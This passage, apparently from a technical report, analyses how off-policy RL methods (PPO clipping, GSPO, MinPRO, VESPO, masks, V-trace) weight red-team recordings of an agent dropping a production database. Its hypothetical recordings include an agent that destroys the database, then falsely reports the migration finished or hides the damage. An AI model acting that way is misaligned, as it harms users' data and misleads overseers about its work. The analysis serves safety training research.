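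Hilton and colleagues propose a decoupled objective that uses both policies. Let $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ be a recent copy of the model, and let $\rho = \pi / \pi_{\text{prox}}$. Each example contributes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\, \min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With a fresh copy, $\rho$ is 1 and the clip lets the recorded drop through. But the importance weight in front is $0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002$, so the total weight is −0.000002. This removes nearly all the signal, whereas the clip in standard PPO removed all of it. The difference matters when the penalty is large, because the signal in decoupled PPO still scales with the penalty.

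| Anchor policy | First-step weight, penalty of 1 | First-step weight, penalty of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True behaviour policy | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh copy of the current model | −1 | −1,000,000 |
| Decoupled: both | −0.000002 | −2 |

Hilton and colleagues tested the three choices on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They held data in a buffer so that the agent trained on data from an older version of itself. Using a recent copy as the only anchor made training highly unstable even when the data was slightly old. Using the behaviour policy as the only anchor slowed learning unnecessarily on slightly old data, although the extra stability helped when the data was very old. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data was about eight rounds (more than 500,000 game steps) old.

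These results favour decoupling for data from an agent's own recent past. They are weaker evidence about recorded catastrophes, because an agent differs far more from a red team than from its own version eight rounds earlier. The instability with a recent copy arose when the wrong denominator affected every example in the batch. A developer who uses a recent copy only for a few recorded drops would still be taking a smaller risk of the same kind.

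### When nobody knows the behaviour policy's probabilities

A developer who samples from a red-team model can save the probability of each action, but a trajectory written by a person has no recorded probabilities. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) points out that the ratio may be impossible to compute even for text from another model, because the probabilities are often inaccessible or the other model tokenizes text differently.

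When an engineer inserts a command, $\mu$ is 1 for the command's tokens and PPO clips the example. If a model wrote the surrounding text, $\mu$ for those tokens is the probability that model gave them.

Another option is to put a copy of the current model in the denominator as a stand-in. *RL-PLUS* (2025) shows that this is systematically biased for data from other sources, and *Learning Like Humans* found that treating expert solutions as the model's own could reduce performance on complex reasoning tasks. *RL-PLUS* instead uses multiple importance sampling, where the denominator combines several candidate policies. This prevents a very small denominator from producing a huge weight, but the drop's ratio is too small, not too large. An equal blend of the red team and the current model gives the drop a probability of about 0.25, so its ratio is 0.000004, still far below the bound.

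Sometimes the developer can make the probability computable by having the model generate the text. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) gives a model hints on problems it cannot solve, then trains it on the resulting correct answers without the hints. The ratio's denominator is the old model's probability of the answer given the hint, which can be computed exactly. The same method would work for a prompt that provokes the model into dropping a database. But if the prompt raises the probability of the drop to 0.5, the ratio when training without the prompt is again 0.000002.

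Mixed trajectories are harder to correct. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces some of a model's tokens with tokens from an earlier trained policy. Correcting each token separately misrepresents how the whole response was generated and often makes training unstable, so the method uses one smoothed ratio per response. It also excludes mixed responses that don't reach a correct answer, because they can distort the gradient. Applied to safety data, that filter would discard every recorded drop.

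When the ratio is below 0.8, PPO keeps a small gradient for a good action but none for a bad one. An accurate estimate of $\mu$ therefore makes no difference for a bad action unless it brings the ratio above 0.8.

### Bad actions that have become more likely

PPO places no limit on the gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio is far above 1. Suppose an older agent dropped the database once in a million decisions, and its logs contain one such drop. A newer agent drops the database in 10% of its decisions. The ratio is 100,000, and this one record has a weight of −100,000. The update correctly pushes the model away from dropping the database, but a single step that large could damage the whole model.

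Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem while training an agent for the game *Honor of Kings*. Their system learned from games played by many versions of the policy, some very different from the current one. For negative advantages they added a second bound:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\; cA\Big)$$

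"Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning" sets $c = 3$ for this second bound, known as dual clipping, so an example with $A = -1$ can never lower the objective by more than 3. The agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against strong human players. The paper's experiments that removed individual parts of the system did not test removing dual clipping, so we can't tell how much it helped.

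Liu and Chen's ABC-GRPO (*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, 2026) clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 before multiplying by the advantage, and omits PPO's minimum. The objective is then constant in all four out-of-bounds cases. In their example, a token with $r = 5$ and $A = -1$ gives −5 under plain PPO, −3 under dual clipping and −1.2 under ABC-GRPO.

These numbers are values of the objective, although Liu and Chen describe them as updates of decreasing size. The derivation in their appendix gives a gradient weight of −5 for plain PPO and zero for the other two. Truncated methods limit the importance weight instead, so a weight capped at 3 still multiplies the gradient by 3 however high the ratio goes. Lambert draws a similar contrast between PPO and CISPO, which clips the weight so that every token still receives a gradient.

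| Gradient weight for A = −1 | r = 0.000002 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Dual clipping, c = 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| ABC-GRPO | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance weight capped at 3 | −0.000002 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Bounding the objective therefore removes an example's gradient once the bad action has become several times more likely than in the data. In on-policy training, this lasts only until the next batch, when the ratio returns to 1. The ratio doesn't reset for a fixed recording that keeps its original $\mu$. With the red team's $\mu$ of 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 2, so dual clipping at 3 never takes effect. Under ABC-GRPO, however, the recorded drop has a gradient only while the agent's own probability of dropping the database is between 40% and 60%, so an agent that dropped it 90% of the time would learn nothing from the example.

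Liu and Chen nevertheless found that the tighter bound helped in mathematics training. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a useful step in a failed solution gets a negative advantage. A few such tokens had very high ratios. The average ratio was 1.0002, but the highest was about 40. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three sets of competition problems with 64 attempts at each problem.

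| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% | 0.036 |
| Dual clipping, c = 3 | 34.5% | 61.7% | 0.032 |
| ABC-GRPO | 38.3% | 70.3% | 0.39 |

Adding only the bound for bad actions with high ratios raised the share of problems solved at least once to 67.2%, which is most of the improvement. Liu and Chen's results suggest that where the bound lies matters at least as much as having one, although they conclude that having some finite bound matters more. Loosening this bound from 1.2 to 1.3 reduced entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are, from 0.39 to 0.045. Dual clipping with a bound of 3 only matched GRPO's average accuracy and raised the share of problems solved at least once by 2.3 points.

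Switching off the gradient for negative examples helps largely by ignoring tokens that probably should not have had a negative advantage. A command that deletes a production database should have one, so switching off its gradient removes a useful training signal without that benefit. If the concern is a single enormous step, capping the importance weight prevents it while still making the command less likely.

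### When negative examples dominate the gradient

Negative examples can also have too much influence. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO on data from slightly older versions of the same model. They found that tokens with negative advantages outnumbered those with positive advantages and contributed more to the policy-gradient loss. They say this is because models write longer responses to difficult questions, which they more often get wrong, and because most responses early in training are failures. With older data, entropy fell faster and training sometimes collapsed.

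This is compatible with the zero gradient for the recorded drop, because the dominant tokens come from the model's recent mistakes and their ratios are mostly near or above 1.

BAPO adjusts the two clipping bounds for every update, with a target of at least 40% of the loss coming from positive tokens. The lower bound starts at 0.6 and the upper bound at 1.2. While the positive share is below the target, the algorithm raises the upper bound in steps of 0.05, to at most 3.0, and the lower bound in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9. Raising the upper bound keeps more positive tokens whose probability has risen. Raising the lower bound removes more negative tokens whose probability has fallen. For example, a negative token with a ratio of 0.7 contributes to the update when the lower bound is 0.6 but not when it is 0.9.

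On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, BAPO scored higher than GRPO at both model sizes.

| Model | GRPO, 2024 | BAPO, 2024 | GRPO, 2025 | BAPO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 69.2 | 70.8 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 84.6 | 87.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

The recorded drop gets no gradient at any setting of BAPO, since its ratio is far below even 0.6. To include it, the bound would have to be below 0.000002, which would also admit every other unlikely negative token in the batch, and the drop would get a weight of only −0.000002. When Xi and colleagues tried a lower bound in a preliminary experiment, the additional unlikely negative tokens reduced performance and made entropy fall faster.

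Adding recorded drops to a BAPO batch could also affect the other examples. BAPO calculates the positive share from the values of the clipped terms, including constants that have no gradient, each multiplied by the token's probability under the policy that generated it. With a penalty of a million and no normalisation of advantages, one recorded drop would add $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 300{,}000$ to the negative side. The algorithm would then raise both bounds to their limits and discard more of the agent's ordinary mistakes, even though the recorded drop has no effect on the policy itself. Leaving recorded drops out of the calculation would avoid this.

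## Long trajectories: products of ratios and rules that drop whole responses

The running example treats the database drop as one action with one ratio. A language model writes its commands token by token, though, and an agent's trajectory also contains its reasoning and all its earlier commands. Each token has its own ratio $r_t$, and the ratio for the whole trajectory is the product:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

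Suppose a recorded response has 200 tokens, and the current policy gives each one 80% of the probability that the behaviour policy gave it. No single ratio is unusual, but their product is $W = 0.8^{200} \approx 4 \times 10^{-20}$. If instead five tokens are ten times as likely under the current policy and the rest are equally likely under both, $W$ is 100,000.

A second example recording of 200 tokens separates the dangerous action from differences in writing style. Token 150, which commits the agent to dropping the database, has the usual ratio of 0.000002, and every other token has a ratio of 1.

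### The exact weight for each token

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) and *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) both prove that the exact weight for token $t$ is the product of the ratios up to and including that token. The ratios of later tokens average to 1 under the behaviour policy, so including them only adds noise. PPO and GRPO use only $r_t$, the ratio for token $t$ itself, so they don't account for whether the current policy would have written the preceding text.

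The prefix product is exact but noisy. If the token ratios are independent and each has variance $\delta$, the variance of the product at token $t$ is

$$(1 + \delta)^t - 1$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a typical ratio is within about 0.22 of 1. The variance of the product is about 10 after 50 tokens and about 17,000 after 200.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues train with the prefix product and clip its logarithm, with bounds that widen in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ because the logarithm's typical size grows at that rate. Their method had a higher average score than GRPO and GSPO on mathematics problems that the model could use Python to solve. The recorded drop still falls outside the wider bounds. If the bound is 0.2 at the first token, it is 2.4 at token 150, and the drop's log-ratio is −13.1. The drop gets no gradient, and neither do the 50 tokens after it.

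The proof also assumes that each token has its own advantage, but in practice the method gives every token the advantage of the whole response, as GRPO does. This penalises the wrong part of the recording. The first 149 tokens might be a sensible inspection of the database. Their prefix product is still 1, and their advantage is −1 because the red team went on to drop the database. The current policy would almost never continue that way, so those tokens should get almost no penalty.

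### Cheaper substitutes

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the ratio should apply to the whole response because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

Taking the $T$-th root keeps responses of different lengths on one scale and stops a few tokens from causing large swings in the ratio. For the recorded drop, $s = 0.000002^{1/200} = 0.94$. GSPO's clipping bounds in the paper's experiments are 0.9997 and 1.0004, so this ratio is below the lower bound and the whole response gets no gradient. A response with one such token would avoid clipping only if it had at least about 44,000 tokens.

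MinPRO, the method that Lei and colleagues propose, replaces the product of all earlier ratios with the smallest of them:

$$w_t = r_t \times \min_{i<t} r_i$$

In the recording where every ratio is 0.8, the weight is 0.64 from the second token onwards, while the exact product would fall to $4 \times 10^{-20}$ by the end. MinPRO caps the weight at 5 but sets no minimum above zero. The rationale is that once the text contains a token the current policy would hardly ever write, later tokens should also have little influence. The drop and everything after it therefore get a weight of about 0.000002. This low weight also removes any lesson about what to do after the accident, such as restoring a backup instead of hiding the damage.

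VESPO, from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, keeps the full product but passes it through a smooth function:

$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1 - W)}$$

The function equals 1 at $W = 1$ and approaches zero as $W$ becomes very small or very large, so no response can have a very large weight. The constants $(c_1, c_2)$ are (2, 3) for positive advantages and (3, 2) for negative ones. At $W = 0.5$, a good response has a weight of 1.12 and a bad one has 0.34. Shen and colleagues chose this asymmetry to avoid penalising responses that are already unlikely, and training became unstable when they used (2, 3) for both. For the recorded drop, the weight is $6 \times 10^{-17}$, which would reduce even a penalty of a million to $6 \times 10^{-11}$.

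The table shows what each method does to the recording with one dangerous token, for an advantage of −1 and before any division by length.

| Weight | Bias | Variance | Tokens before the drop | The drop | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ratio with PPO clipping | Ignores earlier text | Low | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Full product | None | Very high | −0.000002 | −0.000002 | −0.000002 |
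| Prefix product, unclipped | None with exact token advantages | High | −1 | −0.000002 | −0.000002 |
| MinPRO | Some | Low | −1 | −0.000002 | −0.000002 |
| Geometric mean, unclipped | Some | Low | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| GSPO (geometric mean, clipped) | Some | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VESPO | Some | Bounded | −6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | −6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | −6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The first row is arguably the worst outcome, because per-token clipping removes the gradient from the one token that should be penalized and leaves the full penalty on the 199 harmless tokens.

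The unclipped geometric mean is the only weight in the table that keeps a substantial push on the drop. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant, GSPO-token, that allows a different advantage for each token, so a developer could give the drop −1 and the other tokens 0. With a much looser lower bound of 0.9 for recorded examples, the clip would not stop the gradient until the product of the ratios reached $0.9^{200} = 7 \times 10^{-10}$, when the drop's probability would be about $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$. This stopping point depends heavily on length. For a recording of 2,000 tokens, the same bound would let the product fall to about $10^{-92}$, which is effectively no limit. Using GSPO on recorded examples in this way is untested; Zheng and colleagues applied it to the model's own recent rollouts.

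For ordinary training on old rollouts, low variance seems to matter more than exactness. Lei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rollouts 64 to 79 updates old and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 58.3% with MinPRO, 57.3% when the geometric mean of the prefix replaced MinPRO's weight, and 52.7% when the exact prefix product replaced it.

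The ranking of the methods is less certain. In the same comparison, VESPO scored 55.1%, below the 56.6% of CISPO, which caps each token's weight separately. Shen and colleagues found the reverse on a 30-billion-parameter model, where VESPO scored 70.0% and CISPO scored 48.7% on four benchmarks. They also dispute the need for length normalisation. When they added it to VESPO, long responses dominated the gradient and training collapsed after about 350 steps.

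### Dropping the whole response

Masking handles the same problem more simply, by removing a doubtful response from the update instead of weighting it. Even fresh rollouts have some mismatch, because developers usually generate text with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with separate training software, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, drop a response if the two policies differ too much at any one token. They measure the difference by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\mu/\pi)$ over the tokens that $\mu$ might produce. In one version the limit is 0.05. At the decision in the running example the divergence is at least

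$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.000001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999999} \approx 6.2$$

This is more than 100 times the limit, so the mask discards the recording. The mask would also discard it if the red team had backed up the database at that point, because the divergence depends on every action the red team might have taken there.

The argument for such a strict rule is that small differences between the two policies add up over a long response. The classical bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the length. For 4,096 tokens with a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound is 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1. Li, Liu and colleagues reduce it to 4.1 under further assumptions about the policies and call their guarantee non-vacuous, but this still exceeds the largest possible reward. Their experiments are more persuasive, since masking kept training stable on mathematics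 problems where PPO clipping made the instability worse.

The paper also has an example directly relevant to recorded catastrophes, in which a token has probability 0.9 under the policy that generated it and 0.001 under the one in training. The paper gives the ratio as about 900 and warns that PPO would let through a huge gradient if the token had a negative advantage. But by the paper's own definition the ratio is $0.001/0.9 = 0.0011$, so PPO would clip the gradient to zero. The warning applies when the two probabilities are swapped.

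### DeepSeek's mask for negative examples

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes a mask that drops only responses with negative advantages. It multiplies every token's term in the GRPO objective by

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } \dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

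The developer chooses the threshold $\delta$. The behaviour policy's probability is in the numerator, so tokens that are unlikely under the current policy raise the average.

DeepSeek-AI argues for the mask on the grounds that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while bad responses from a very different policy can mislead it or destabilise training. The company reports that the mask stabilised some training runs. This reasoning suits mathematics, where a model makes plenty of mistakes of its own, but an agent that deletes the database once in a million decisions has almost no examples of that mistake to learn from.

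Whether the mask keeps a recorded drop depends mostly on the other tokens. In the recording with one dangerous token, the drop has a log-ratio of $\ln 500{,}000 = 13.1$ and the other 199 tokens have 0, so the average is 0.066. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the mask keeps the response. An engineer could produce such a recording by editing the drop command into one of the agent's own rollouts.

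The response passes the mask, but GRPO still applies clipping to each token separately, so the drop gets no gradient and the penalty falls on the 199 harmless tokens. It would be better for the mask to discard this response.

In the recording where every ratio is 0.8, perhaps because another model wrote it in a different style, the average is 0.22. The mask drops the whole response, including any dangerous command in it. A slight difference in style throughout a response therefore raises the average more than three times as much as one catastrophic token does. The average also depends on length. The catastrophic token's drop would average 0.26 in a response of 50 otherwise familiar tokens.

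### Cancellation and the sign of the advantage

Averaging log-ratios has another weakness, because positive and negative values cancel. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tokens with ratios of 10 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 1, although each token's probability has changed tenfold. In the running example, the other 199 tokens would cancel the 13.1 from the drop if each were about 7% more likely under the current policy than under the red team.

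Their fix is to take absolute values before averaging. CARM keeps a response only if

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\log r_t|\Big) \le \tau$$

They tried thresholds $\tau$ from 1.02 to 1.04. On 1,024 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, a mask based on the signed average (threshold 1.005) accepted 195 responses that CARM (threshold 1.02) rejected, and rejected only one that CARM accepted. In one response of 8,619 tokens, about 90% of the total change cancelled out in the signed average.

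CARM rejects the 200-token response with the recorded drop at all of these thresholds, because its score is at least $e^{0.066} = 1.07$. To pass the loosest threshold, 1.04, the response would need at least 335 tokens, even if every other token matched perfectly.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether a mask should apply only to negative examples, as DeepSeek's does. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with CARM's score and kept the threshold the same within each task.

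| Responses that the mask can drop | AIME, average of 2024–2026 | LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign of advantage | 75.63% | 50.58% |
| Negative advantage only | 60.28% | 42.22% |
| None (no mask) | 70.42% | 38.46% |

On AIME, masking only negative examples was about ten points worse than using no mask. On programming, it helped a little, but much less than masking both positive and negative examples. Zhang, Lu and colleagues explain that a correct response can also be out of date, and that PPO clipping doesn't remove all of its tokens. The ablation is only indirect evidence about DeepSeek's mask, which uses the signed average and may have a very different threshold.

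CARM's best score on AIME was 77.50%, compared with 74.03% for the signed mask, but its advantage is less certain than these scores suggest because the researchers used AIME scores to select both the training checkpoint and the threshold. Across all the thresholds they tried, CARM ranged from 72.99% to 77.50% and the signed mask from 69.65% to 74.03%.

Both masks dropped more than half of all responses during mathematics training and still improved accuracy. These experiments measure accuracy in mathematics and programming, so they do not show whether an agent would still learn to avoid dangerous actions when very off-policy data is discarded. A mask could discard every recorded catastrophe without lowering the model's AIME score.

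### Removing the unlikely token from the vocabulary

*Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) excludes very unlikely tokens from both sampling and training. It shows that numerical differences between the inference engine and the training software can change the log-probability of a rare token much more than that of a near-certain one. When the engine samples a rare token, it has usually overestimated the token's probability, and these errors accumulate over a response. The method keeps a token only if its probability is at least $e^{-13}$ (about 0.0000023) times that of the most likely token.

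In the running example, the ratio of the drop's probability to that of the most likely action is $0.000001 / 0.70 = 0.0000014$. This ratio is just below the cut-off, so the drop has zero probability under the constrained policy, and a recording of it provides no gradient. On AIME 2025, combining this method with a mask raised the best score by 26.55% relative to the unmodified algorithm.

If the deployed agent samples by the same rule, it cannot drop the database in this state, which is a stronger guarantee than any small probability. The guarantee holds only while the probability of dropping the database stays below the cut-off. In a context that raises it to 1%, the agent can drop the database again, and training on the recording will not have lowered that probability.

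## V-trace and truncated weights in actor-critic training

Actor-critic methods train a critic alongside the policy (the actor). The critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state, and the methods use these estimates to compute an advantage for each action. They can therefore give a database drop a different advantage from the harmless tokens around it, whereas GRPO gives the whole response one advantage. With off-policy data, both the critic and the policy need importance weights.

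*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) introduced V-trace to supply these weights. In this system, many machines played video games and sent recordings to a central learner. The learner could update its policy several times before it used a recording, so the data was slightly off-policy. V-trace caps the importance ratios to keep the correction from becoming too noisy.

### The V-trace target and its two caps

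The temporal-difference error compares the critic's estimate for a state with what happened one step later:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

V-trace uses two capped copies of the importance ratio $r_t$ at each step:

$$\rho_t = \min(\bar\rho,\, r_t), \qquad c_t = \min(\bar c,\, r_t), \qquad \bar\rho \ge \bar c$$

The critic then moves $V(s_t)$ towards the target

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\,\big(c_t\, c_{t+1} \cdots c_{k-1}\big)\, \rho_k\, \delta_k$$

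For $k = t$ the product in brackets is empty and equals 1.

The cap $\bar\rho$ determines which policy the critic evaluates. Espeholt and colleagues prove that, with a table of values, the estimates converge to the value of

$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a \mid s),\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)}{\sum_b \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b \mid s),\, \pi(b \mid s)\big)}$$

This policy lies between the behaviour policy and the current one. If the red team in the running example drops the database half the time and otherwise chooses among the three safe actions in the same proportions as the agent, each safe action has a ratio of about 2.

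| Cap ρ̄ | Weight on the drop | Weight on each safe action | Drop probability of the evaluated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.000002 | 2 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.000002 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.5 |

The weight on the drop is the same in every row because the cap only reduces weights that exceed it. Lowering the cap raises the drop's weight relative to the safe actions only by shrinking theirs. In the last row, all the weights are equal and the critic evaluates the red team's policy. A developer who set the cap that low and multiplied the learning rate by 500,000 to compensate would in effect be training without the importance ratio.

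The cap $\bar c$ controls how strongly a later error affects the estimates for earlier states. It changes the speed and variance of learning but not the values the critic converges to. Five ratios of 10 in a row would multiply to 100,000, but with $\bar c = 1$ the product cannot exceed 1. With $\bar c = 0$, the variance would be lower still, but each pass over the data would carry information back only one step.

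Espeholt and colleagues set both caps to 1 after finding that $\bar\rho = 1$ worked better than 10 or 100. They compared V-trace with three simpler methods on five tasks in a 3D game environment. When half of each batch came from a buffer of older recordings, V-trace scored best on four of the five tasks. On a laser-tag task, it scored 34.5, compared with 2.8 for training with no correction.

One of the simpler methods left out the ratio and added 0.000001 during the gradient calculation to avoid numerical problems with the logarithm of very small probabilities. If the constant goes inside the logarithm, it multiplies the gradient by $\pi/(\pi + 0.000001)$. The recorded drop would then keep half of its unweighted gradient, far more than it keeps under V-trace. This method scored 3.9 on laser tag, so a rule that happens to preserve the signal from unlikely actions can still be a poor correction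 for ordinary data.

### A database drop with a delayed penalty

Suppose a recording has three steps. In state $s_0$ the red team drops the database. In $s_1$ it takes an ordinary migration step. In $s_2$ it tells the user the migration has finished, the user discovers the loss, and the reward is −1. The first two rewards are 0.

Assume that the current policy is as likely as the red team to take the two later actions once it is in those states, so their ratios are 1. There is no discounting, both caps are 1, and the critic starts with an estimate of 0 for every state. The targets are easiest to compute backwards, using an equivalent form of the definition:

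$$v_t = V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\delta_t + \gamma\, c_t\,\big(v_{t+1} - V(s_{t+1})\big)$$

This gives

$$v_2 = 0 + 1 \times (-1) = -1$$

$$v_1 = 0 + 1 \times 0 + 1 \times (-1 - 0) = -1$$

$$v_0 = 0 + 0.000002 \times 0 + 0.000002 \times (-1 - 0) = -0.000002$$

On this first pass, the weight $c_0$ blocks the penalty from reaching $s_0$. Once the critic has learned that $s_1$ is worth −1, the temporal-difference error at $s_0$ becomes −1, but $\rho_0$ reduces it to −0.000002. The target for $s_0$ hardly changes in either case.

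This result is right for the critic, because the value of $s_0$ is the current policy's expected return from that state, and that policy loses the database only once in a million visits.

The policy update at each step is

$$\rho_t\,\big(R_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

| | Drop the database (s₀) | Continue the migration (s₁) | Report success (s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
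| Importance ratio | 0.000002 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic's target | −0.000002 | −1 | −1 |
| Policy weight, untrained critic | −0.000002 | −1 | −1 |
| Policy weight, trained critic | −0.000002 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the update penalises the two later actions at full strength, much as GRPO would. After the critic has learned that both states are already bad, those penalties disappear. (Reporting success deserves some blame of its own if it was dishonest, but a single penalty for the loss can't express that.)

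For the drop, the bracket in the policy update is $0 + (-1) - 0 = -1$, which is the correct advantage. The critic correctly assigns a value of −1 to the state that follows dropping the database, but the ratio in front of the bracket removes almost all of this information from the policy update. The critic's estimates still affect the updates for actions that the agent samples. If one of the agent's own rollouts reaches a state that the critic assigns a low value because it resembles $s_1$, the action that led there gets a low advantage even if the recording ends before any penalty arrives.

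The later ratios may not be near 1. If the red team hides damage that the agent would have reported, the ratio at $s_1$ is small too, and the critic learns little about $s_1$ from this recording. To learn the value of the agent's own behaviour there, the critic would need recordings of someone reporting the loss or restoring a backup.

### When V-trace favours the wrong action

Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, showed that the cap can also mislead the policy. They rewrite the V-trace gradient as an average over the current policy:

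$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[\min(r, \bar\rho)\, Q\, \nabla \log \pi\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\omega\, Q\, \nabla \log \pi\big], \qquad \omega = \min\Big(1,\; \bar\rho\,\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\Big)$$

The policy therefore learns as though each action's value were $\omega Q$ instead of $Q$. The factor $\omega$ is below 1 for actions that the current policy takes much more often than the behaviour policy did.

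Schmitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, whose true values are 2 and 5. The behaviour policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy with 0.5 and 0.5. With $\bar\rho = 1$, truncation multiplies the values by 1 and 0.2, so they become 2 and 1. The gradient then raises the probability of the worse action, and the policy converges to it. They conclude that V-trace is not guaranteed to find a locally optimal policy, even if it starts with the optimal value function.

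Schmitt and colleagues say that, for simplicity, their example omits the baseline V-trace normally subtracts. A baseline changes the average update only when the weights are capped, as they are here. In the counterexample, V-trace evaluates a policy that chooses the two actions with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6, so its value estimate is 2.5. Subtracting this gives $1 \times (2 - 2.5) = -0.5$ for the worse action and $0.2 \times (5 - 2.5) = 0.5$ for the better one, so the update favors the better action. The bias can still cause errors in longer tasks, because V-trace estimates the return after an action under $\pi_{\bar\rho}$ instead of $\pi$.

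For the recorded drop, $\mu/\pi$ is 500,000, so $\omega$ is 1 and there is no distortion.

The distortion appears in the opposite case, when the agent takes a bad action more often than it appears in the data. Suppose the database drop occurs once in a million decisions in the old logs, and a newer agent drops the database in 10% of its decisions. The ratio is 100,000, and V-trace caps it at 1. With an advantage of −1, the drop should contribute an average of −0.1 per decision to the gradient, but it contributes only −0.000001. In the form without a baseline, the cap does more than slow learning. It shrinks the drop's value from −1 to −0.00001, so the drop looks better than any harmless failure with a value of −0.1 and an $\omega$ of 1.

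### Mixing in the agent's own data

Schmitt and colleagues' remedy is to make a fraction $\alpha$ of each batch on-policy. If the two policies visit a state equally often, the policy then learns from

$$Q^{\alpha} = \alpha\, Q + (1 - \alpha)\, \omega\, Q$$

In the counterexample, the better action ranks higher only if $5\alpha + (1 - \alpha) > 2$, so more than a quarter of the data must be on-policy. The required fraction is smaller in tasks where the best action is much better than the others, and it can be zero when the distortion doesn't change which action ranks highest.

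The experiments mixed on-policy and replayed data on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D environment. Training was stable when a half, a quarter or an eighth of each batch was on-policy, and an eighth made the best use of new data. When all the data came from the replay buffer, performance fell sharply. This agent did subtract a baseline, so the two-action counterexample cannot alone explain the drop.

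Making one eighth of the data on-policy would help considerably for the agent that drops the database 10% of the time. Its own rollouts contain many drops, so the average contribution goes from −0.000001 to about −0.0125. Mixing changes nothing for the agent in the running example, because its own rollouts and the red team's recordings both contribute −0.000001 per decision. Mixing removes bias, but bias is not the reason the gradient for the recorded drop is tiny.

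### A test for irrelevant data

In the same work, up to ten agents with different settings trained at once and shared their recordings. Without further changes, sharing did worse than using no replay, and raising $\bar\rho$ did not fix it. Schmitt and colleagues therefore discarded data from any state in which the behaviour policy was too different from the current one. The resulting agent, LASER, reached a median of 448% of the human score on 57 Atari games after 200 million frames, then the best result for that amount of data.

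The test compares whole probability distributions instead of using the ratio for the recorded action. The paper's text defines the difference as $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\rho})$, but the pseudocode uses $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$. The two versions can produce very different results for recorded drops.

| Source of the recorded drop | KL(π‖π_ρ̄), as in the text | KL(π‖μ), as in the pseudocode |
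|---|---|---|
| Red team drops the database half the time and otherwise acts like the agent | 0.0000003 | 0.69 |
| Red team drops the database half the time and never asks the user | Infinite | Infinite |
| Engineer writes the drop command into the transcript | Infinite | Infinite |

Both versions reject an inserted command at any threshold. They also reject a red team that never does something the agent often does. In the first row, the version in the text would accept the data and the version in the pseudocode would reject it at any threshold below 0.69.

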